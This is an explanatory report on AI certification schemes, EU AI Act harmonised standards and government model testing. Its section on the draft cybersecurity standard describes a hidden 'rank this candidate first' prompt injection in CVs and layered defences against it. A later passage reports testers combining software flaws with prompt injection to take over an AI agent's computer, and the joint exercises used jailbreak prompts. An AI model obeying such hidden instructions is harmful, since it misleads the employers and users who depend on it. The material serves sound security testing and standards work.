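Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three further schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. They differ considerably in what they test.

One BSI scheme assesses high-risk biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance, against the EU's AI Act. BSI has had temporary accreditation for this work from the Dutch accreditation body since March 2026, but no EU government has yet designated it as a notified body, an organisation that can assess products under the law. The scheme is therefore a pilot that helps companies prepare for the legal assessment but can't replace it.

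Another tests applications built on large language models. The testers can measure the quality of summaries and whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant to the context and free of toxic language. They test the finished application, with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards. This matters because two hospitals can build on the same language model and get very different results if one connects it to an outdated drug database. The customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses. Biometric Update's list of measures doesn't include resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection, so a buyer worried about attackers would have to ask for those tests separately.

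The last of BSI's new schemes assesses how a developer manages the risks of one product. It uses ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A successful applicant gets a certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark. The mark is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a single product than to a statement about the product's performance.

BSI already had a mark that does cover performance. In January 2026 the AI company iVolution received it after tests showed that its models and datasets performed as reported, according to BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026). Confirming a maker's figures is useful because self-testing easily inflates them. But confirming that a detector finds 70% of tumours, as its maker reported, doesn't make it good enough for a hospital.

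Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect products such as cars and lifts, plan to start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. They tried it out with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care-advice service. The most demanding of the three certifications on offer, AI Assurance, includes tests of selected properties such as resistance to unexpected inputs, according to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. This is closer to what the hospital with the old X-ray machine needs, provided that the tests include images like its own.

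IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs an ethics certification programme called CertifAIEd. IEEE-authorised assessors judge a product on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Robustness isn't one of the four criteria, so a certified product could still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### AIUC-1 and the insurance incentive

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can send messages, change records or spend money. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to offer standards, audits and liability cover together.

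AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. An auditor chosen by the vendor examines documents and other evidence once a year. AIUC itself attacks the agent to see whether, for example, prompt injection can make it take an action it shouldn't, and repeats these tests every quarter. BSI is one of the auditors, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

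The table compares AIUC-1 with three of the other schemes. The company being assessed pays in every case. Biometric Update gives no retest interval for the two BSI schemes. A buyer should ask about retesting, because an update to the underlying model can suddenly change how an application behaves.

| Scheme | What the assessors examine | Who examines it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body | Yearly, with a full audit every three years |
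| BSI's language-model assessment | What one application produces | BSI | – |
| BSI's risk management assessment | How a developer manages one product's risks | BSI | – |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | An auditor and AIUC | Audit yearly, attacks quarterly |

Frequent testing is the main advantage of AIUC-1 for robustness, but the number of attacks is easy to overrate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, obtained AIUC-1 certification for its voice agents in a process that included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If a tester draws 5,000 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of the collection would work. Real attackers adapt their attacks to the agent instead of drawing them at random, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

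Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent the certificate covers, with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check that the audit covered the version they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

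His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage.

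This reply works if AIUC can expect to lose money by certifying and insuring a careless agent. In an invented example, AIUC earns $20,000 for a certificate and $15,000 for a year's insurance, and a careless agent has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million claim. If AIUC certifies and insures that agent, it earns $35,000 but pays out $50,000 on average, so it can expect to lose $15,000. A certifier that sells no insurance would keep its $20,000 whatever happened. But if the policy pays at most $200,000, the expected claim is only $10,000, and AIUC can expect to make $25,000 from the careless agent. AIUC's incentive to refuse such agents is also weak if vendors buy the certificate without the insurance, if AIUC passes the risk on to another insurer, or if the people harmed never make a claim.

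Insurers have improved safety before. By AIUC's own account, reported in Fortune, insurers helped create the American laboratory that tests electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash-test standards. Those insurers could learn from large numbers of fires and crashes. An insurer of AI agents has only a few years of claims, so it will find it harder to tell a careful vendor from a careless one.

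### Which firms apply for certificates

Even an honest certifier can end up with a poor group of certified firms if unsafe firms are more likely to apply than safe ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms are unsafe, and that a scheme passes 90% of the safe firms that apply and 40% of the unsafe ones. If every firm applies, 630 safe firms and 120 unsafe ones get certificates, so 16% of certified firms are unsafe, compared with 30% of all firms.

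But firms that customers distrust have more reason to want a certificate than firms with good reputations, which may see no need for one. The next table shows what happens if all 300 unsafe firms apply and fewer of the safe ones do.

| How often unsafe firms apply, compared with safe firms | Safe firms certified | Unsafe firms certified | Unsafe share of certified firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 630 | 120 | 16% |
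| Twice as often | 315 | 120 | 28% |
| Three times as often | 210 | 120 | 36% |

If unsafe firms apply at twice the rate of safe ones, the certificate is almost worthless to a buyer. At three times the rate, certified firms are more likely to be unsafe than uncertified ones. The turning point is 2.25, because the scheme is 2.25 times as likely to pass a safe applicant as an unsafe one (90% divided by 40%). A stricter scheme can withstand more adverse selection. If it passed only 10% of unsafe applicants, about 9% of certified firms would be unsafe even if unsafe firms applied twice as often.

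This has happened with seals for websites. The seal from TRUSTe, a well-known certifier, was supposed to show that a site handled personal information properly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most popular sites. He judged them using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to each site with a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

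Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

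TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure shows whether the sites that passed were trustworthy. In the example above, the scheme rejects a quarter of applicants when every firm applies, yet 16% of the firms it certifies are unsafe. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman thought users took the seal as a general sign of good practice, so he tested what they cared about. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

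BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. An AI certifier that tests thoroughly may have the same problem, because thorough tests are slow and expensive, and firms can choose an easier certificate.

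### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' incentives matter. Factories there that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

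For these factories, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than most audits should have cost, so their auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
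- In the second year they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Towards the end, the engineers also measured pollution at factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for dust and soot were above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

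The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the scheme. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above them.

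Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, since reported pollution jumped when those payments began. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Still, the old system in Gujarat had many of the safeguards that AI certification relies on. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. These safeguards weren't enough while the factory chose and paid the auditor. ISO/IEC 42006 should make AI auditors more competent, but they may still choose not to report the problems they find.

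An AI scheme could copy much of the experiment. Vendors could pay into a fund, the scheme could assign auditors at random, and a second team could repeat some of the tests unannounced. In current practice, clients have more say in the audit. LRQA, for example, agrees the dates, the audit team and the parts of the business to visit with the company beforehand. Repeating an audit is easier for some schemes than others. A second team can run the same 5,000 attacks on an agent and compare the results, but two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company's risk assessment is good enough.

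Established certifiers do have more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat. BSI certifies companies in many industries, and a scandal over AI would hurt the rest of its business. But the same was true of the credit-rating agencies, so reputation alone is unlikely to be enough.

### The case for certificates

Defenders of certification can fairly answer that without it, most buyers would have to rely on the vendor's word, not a thorough independent test. A hospital's purchasing department can't examine a neural network, but it can refuse to buy from a company that has no certificate. An insurer likewise needs a way to decide which AI agents to cover and at what price. According to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the head of the TÜV association said that anyone buying an AI application can often hardly judge how reliably it will work in their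 own business.

They can also point out that bad management causes real failures. The X-ray company that released a version without testing it on portable images had a test, but no routine that made somebody run it. OpenAI's five-day delay in tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own test was a failure to keep track of what its systems were doing, which no accuracy score would have revealed. Such gaps seem to be common. BSI's research found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and that 28% knew which data sources their AI models used. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would at least force a company to look into both.

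There is a good argument that certificates could reduce harm, but the figures certifiers cite mostly measure demand for them. Biometric Update reports a finding, cited by BSI, that 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. In TÜV's survey of 1,009 people in Germany, 73% thought voluntary certificates were important. To check safety, 55% most trusted independent testers, while 6% most trusted manufacturers. BSI and TÜV sell these assessments, and neither survey measured whether certified products fail less often.

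Finding out would require comparing accidents, successful attacks or insurance claims at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones. Edelman could make his comparison because TRUSTe published a list of its members and SiteAdvisor tested every site in the same way, with or without a seal. For agents, a partial list now exists, since the Cloud Security Alliance lets companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its registry. Researchers would still need a tester that attacks certified and uncertified agents in the same way and doesn't depend on their makers for permission or money.

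## European standards that give a presumption of legal compliance, from 2023

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated broad requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of the resulting harmonised standards, authorities must presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may reassure a buyer, but it doesn't establish that a company has met its duties under EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested harmonised standards for AI in 2023, and the Official Journal cited the first one in October 2026.

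The Commission sends its request for a standard to one or more of three recognised bodies: CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. When they have written the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that the product breaks the law. A company may also demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but this usually costs more.

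### What the AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. The Act has been in force since August 2024. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists eight areas in which certain uses are high-risk, including biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement. AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices can be high-risk too.

Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. It covers errors, faults and unusual conditions, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. For software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, accuracy is how often it picks out the suitable applicants. The software should also be robust enough to cope with a CV that arrives as a crooked scan, and secure enough to resist prompt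 injection, such as an applicant hiding the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page.

The Act gives no figure for any of this. The company must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it could still disagree with an authority about whether 85% is appropriate. Harmonised standards could reduce such disagreements. Under Article 40, however, a cited standard gives a presumption of compliance only for the requirements it covers, so a company needs several standards to cover them all.

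### A hiring system and a face-recognition system

Mondaq's article gives the example of a sandwich shop chain that uses AI to screen CVs. The chain has some duties as the user, but most fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider of a hiring system assess itself. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Without harmonised standards, the steps are the same, but the provider has to justify every choice itself if an authority asks. Fines for breaking the rules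 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 43 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for people on a watch list in a stadium's camera footage. If harmonised standards exist and the company that makes the software has applied them in full, it may either assess itself or go to a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a government. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, and can ask for further tests or run its own. When the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

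| Harmonised standards | Hiring system | Remote biometric system |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully applied | Provider assesses itself, with a presumption of conformity | Provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body |
| Missing, or only partly applied | Provider assesses itself and must justify its own methods | Provider must use a notified body |

So a missing standard makes the hiring company's work harder, but prevents the biometric company from assessing itself. Makers of radio equipment have already had this problem. Harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties arrived only in 2025. Before then, nearly all of them had to plan to use expensive notified bodies, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards.

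Biometric systems would get more outside scrutiny without the standards than with them, which people who distrust self-assessment may welcome. But each notified body would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and two could reach different answers. There may also be too few notified bodies, since BSI's biometric scheme, for example, is still a pilot.

The X-ray software in the earlier examples would follow a different route, because medical devices have their own law and notified bodies. A 2026 amendment lets the Commission reduce the AI Act's duties for such products where their own law protects people at least as well, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases. The amendment also clarifies that containing high-risk AI doesn't by itself mean a product needs an outside assessment, if the product's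 own law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards.

### What the committee is writing

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission has asked it for standards for high-risk AI systems on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

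The committee is combining several of these subjects into single texts, according to a September 2025 presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The table gives the stage each text had reached by late 2026 or, for texts marked "target", the date CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Stage or target |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
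| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Public enquiry from May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Trustworthiness framework, including accuracy and robustness | 12 to 15 | Target: end of 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Target: end of 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | 10 | Target: end of 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Target: end of 2026 |

JTC 21 is also working on a standard for computer vision and a guide to how all the texts fit together. The guide, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, is for information only and gives no presumption of conformity.

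The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that implements this standard is presumed to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The presumption doesn't extend to Article 15, so the stadium company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have no presumption that its software recognises faces in the rain or resists an attacker.

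The European Commission decided against letting companies use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of EN 18286, although the two standards are similar. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that the two systems differ in their purpose and in how they define "risk". Its Joint Research Centre had noted the same problem in 2024 in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. International AI standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring company, for example, might regard a biased ranking of applicants as a small risk to its business, but it is a serious risk to the applicants who lose jobs.

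### Whether the robustness standard will set thresholds

The Joint Research Centre's brief said that the standards might be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness, or what accuracy to require, for all high-risk systems. It said they should instead set out how a provider chooses suitable measures and thresholds, what test conditions it must create, and how it reports the results.

If the committee follows this advice, the robustness standard could require the company to identify rain as a relevant condition, test for it, choose a threshold and explain why that threshold is high enough. It won't set the threshold itself, for example by requiring the stadium software to recognise 95% of faces in heavy rain. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 also leaves the threshold to the organisation. But once the Official Journal cites the European standard, an authority that finds the chosen threshold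 too low will have to prove its case against a company that followed the prescribed steps.

No single percentage suits every system, because ranking a CV wrongly has different consequences from misidentifying a person in a crowd. Numerical requirements are more realistic in standards for one type of system or one use, as in the UN rule on cars that cut in on a motorway. The brief mentions separate work on computer vision and language processing, which could provide more specific requirements.

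The Commission will still expect more than a list of steps. Its checklist for reviewing standards requires text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that are reproducible and objectively verifiable. A standard that only told companies to choose "suitable" thresholds would arguably fail. The committee therefore has to write rules precise enough for two assessors to reach the same conclusion about a product, but general enough to cover very different products.

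### The cybersecurity draft

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* covers the part of Article 15 that deals with attackers. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments, began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule.

A provider following the draft first describes its system, what needs protecting and where the system will run. It then identifies weaknesses, threats and risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The measures address five kinds of attack or weakness: poisoned training data, tampering with the model, adversarial inputs, theft of confidential information, and flaws in the model itself. For each, the provider considers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.

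To counter hidden text in a CV, the hiring company might strip invisible characters before the model reads the file (prevent) and flag any CV whose rank changes sharply when the software reads only its visible text (detect). It might send flagged CVs to a human recruiter (respond), correct the fault (resolve) and stop the software from rejecting anyone automatically (control). The draft defines this kind of attack as indirect prompt injection.

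Its definition of an adversarial example is old-fashioned by comparison. It requires a small change to a normal input, as in early research on image classifiers, so it wouldn't cover a jailbreak that completely rewrites a request. The definition of direct prompt injection would cover many such jailbreaks, however, and the draft also has a section on generative models.

According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The freely available part contains no numerical threshold, and its principles give the provider considerable freedom. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. CEN-CENELEC states that following the text doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. The paid part includes a clause headed "Acceptance criteria", but all the rules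 on verification and testing take up only about three pages, so detailed limits for many kinds of product are unlikely.

A clause on what attackers are assumed to know could matter more than any numerical threshold, because many defences for image classifiers failed once attackers knew how they worked. If the final standard lets the hiring company assume that applicants know nothing about its filter, the company may pass with a filter that fails as soon as a description of it appears online. A requirement to test with informed attackers would be more useful than a strict success rate against weak ones.

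EN 18286 took roughly a year to go from enquiry to citation. If prEN 18282 takes as long, the Official Journal could cite it around May 2027, leaving companies about seven months before the high-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems.

### Places to run the tests

Many small companies lack access to a hospital, farm or city street where they can test a product. The EU and its member states have therefore funded four testing and experimentation facilities since 2023, with a combined budget of more than €220 million. They cover health care, manufacturing, agriculture and food, and cities. Each is a network of sites in several countries that offers companies equipment, data, realistic test settings and expert advice.

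The health network could help the maker of the X-ray software test it on images from several hospitals and types of machine. The results could support the technical documentation, but they give no presumption of conformity and don't replace assessment by a notified body. The four sectors also leave out some uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, so the facilities are of little use to a company with a CV-screening system.

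### How the standards fell behind

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission adopted its request and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. JTC 21's presentation gives April 2025 as the first deadline, while Smith says the standards were due by August 2025, and the committee missed both dates.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together. The Commission then issued a revised request with a deadline of August 2026. High-risk duties were due to begin that month, so companies would have had almost no time to use the standards even if they had all arrived on time.

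In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

By then, the law was clearly going to apply before most of the standards existed. EU legislators agreed on an amendment called the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the amendment postponed the high-risk rules to allow time for harmonised standards and other support. The duties for stand-alone systems, including the hiring and stadium software, will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

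The postponement also affects which systems the rules cover. Under the Act, a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to put a hiring system on the market before the duties begin.

According to JTC 21's presentation, the delay arose because the texts were technically complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established methods. The Commission's research centre noted that members had struggled to agree even on which new texts to write.

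The standards' legal effect probably made agreement harder. The law firm CMS pointed out in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that companies usually write standards so that their products will work together, as with video formats, and that following one is normally optional. A firm that loses an argument in JTC 21 may have to redesign its product or give up the presumption of conformity, whereas a firm that loses one over a video format can still sell a different format.

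### Speed against consensus

CMS reported that several committee members warned that the October 2025 measures would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. Standards get much of their authority from people with opposing interests accepting the same text. That authority is weaker if a small group writes the text and no final vote follows.

CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the measures were temporary and met an urgent need. The working groups could still comment on each draft before the enquiry, which remained open to everyone. But the critics' best argument comes from the same statement, which says that when the formal vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious mistake in a fast-tracked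 draft, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the mistake and correct it later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, so its review becomes the main safeguard.

The Omnibus has weakened the case for haste. The measures were a response to duties due to start in August 2026, and the new dates leave more time to deal with comments before publication. Companies need the final texts well before December 2027, but waiting a few extra months for corrections would be less of a burden than redesigning a product to follow a faulty standard.

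### Who sits on the committee

*Bias baked in* (January 2025), by the civil society organisation Corporate Europe Observatory, argued that the technology industry had far too much influence in the bodies writing the AI standards. The organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that July. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

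In its reply, the Commission cited a 2025 JTC 21 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It considered industry's central role reasonable because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups follow the work, and the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These four organisations receive EU money for their work on standards of all kinds, from an average of €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses.

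Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. The committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. An "independent" expert in the survey could be a retired professor or a consultant with a large technology company as a client. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, since an employee whose company pays for the time can attend more meetings than a volunteer. The Commission acknowledges that civil society groups have trouble with the length and cost of standards work. Publishing affiliations would be an easy way to test both claims.

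The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. After the Commission replied, she wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that it had clarified how officials monitor the committee, but that important questions about transparency remained. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act, and her request came more than a month after the citation of EN 18286.

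### Paying to read the rules

CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their standards. Their national members sell the standards, and the income helps pay for new ones. This arrangement is easier to defend for a standard on screw threads than for one that affects whether a hiring system is lawful. A rejected applicant who wanted to know what tests the software should have passed might have to buy several documents.

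The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case brought by the organisations Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards they had requested. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, which now include EN 18286.

The remaining dispute is about access to drafts and minutes. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to preparatory documents, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman replied that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She is concerned that by the time people can read the finished standard for free, the committee has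 already settled the arguments that shaped it.

### Technical experts and fundamental rights

Corporate Europe Observatory also objects that companies are helping to write rules for preventing their own products from violating people's rights. Suppose the hiring software recommends 30% of qualified men for an interview and 24% of equally qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap and estimate how much accuracy the company would lose by reducing it, but whether a six-point gap is acceptable is a question about discrimination, which the engineer can't answer from expertise in neural networks.

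The Commission responds that the law already sets the requirements and the committee only translates them into technical terms. Officials attend the committee's meetings to explain the law, and the Commission checks each standard before citing it. If a cited standard does not meet those requirements, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

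These checks work best when a standard contains a clear choice that people can object to. Parliament could easily debate a five-point limit on the gap, for example. If the standard only tells providers to choose and justify a limit, thousands of companies each make that decision, and outsiders may not learn what they chose. Technical experts therefore still have to answer questions of rights when standards leave out numbers, but those experts are each provider's own staff.

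Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and a product that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance. A public institution that answers to Parliament would then decide the technical requirements, though it would not necessarily have better engineers than the standards bodies. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

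## Testing tools and joint exercises run by governments, from 2023

Until 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models built and ran nearly all the tests of those models themselves. In November of that year, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that such models could cause serious harm. Several governments and leading developers also agreed to cooperate on testing new models before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that companies shouldn't be left to assess their own models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week, and other countries followed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

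Governments employ people who know how hostile states break into networks and which details matter in making a weapon. A company that tests its own chatbot with questions about nerve agents may be unable to judge which answers are dangerous. A government institute also has no model to sell, and it can test several companies' models in the same way without passing one company's secrets to another.

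The American institute's security expertise proved useful in 2025, when its testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They combined two software flaws with a prompt injection and took control of the agent's computer in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the testers' report.

### One evaluation in Inspect

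AISI released Inspect, its framework for writing and running tests of language models, as open-source software in May 2024. A beginner's example in the documentation tests whether a model can follow a short story and has the same parts as a much harder test.

The dataset is a list of stories, each with a question and the correct answer. In one story, somebody moves a pair of boots from a bathtub to a pantry, and the model has to say where the boots were at the beginning. Inspect adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the question to the model, and then asks the model to criticise its answer and write a better one. The scorer, here another call to a language model, compares the final answer with the correct one. Inspect saves all the messages, settings and scores in a log.

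In a hacking test, the model gets a command line on an isolated computer instead of a story. It keeps issuing commands until it finds a hidden password or reaches a limit.

Suppose one laboratory reports that a model got 81 of 100 stories right, and another reports 74. If each wrote its own code, they may never learn why the scores differ. With two Inspect logs, they can compare the answers one by one. They may find that the second laboratory's scorer accepted only exact matches and so marked "in the bathtub" wrong seven times. The second laboratory can then rerun the test with the first one's scorer. If the answers differ, the cause could be chance, because a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of four percentage points.

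A common format doesn't improve a poor test, and it is of limited use for the most sensitive tests. AISI, for example, can't publish its questions on biological weapons without helping people who might try to make such weapons.

Inspect has spread well beyond the British government. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs benchmarks with it and publishes the logs. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, replaced its own software with Inspect for the results it published in January 2026. Anthropic's Petri, a tool that automatically looks for bad behaviour in models, is built on Inspect. The American institute adapted AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test for agents, to run in Inspect.

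### Three rounds of joint testing

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint exercises were mainly meant to test whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results.

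| Exercise | Who ran it | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, made-up facts, several languages |
| February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and Britain | Open and closed models | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |

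In the first exercise, it was hard to measure even a single model consistently on public tests, because small differences in method affected the scores. Testers may word the instructions differently, extract the final answer differently, or rent the model from different hosting companies, some of which compress models to run them more cheaply.

For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, but so did the reliability of the language model that judged the answers. The members checked the model's judgments against those of human reviewers.

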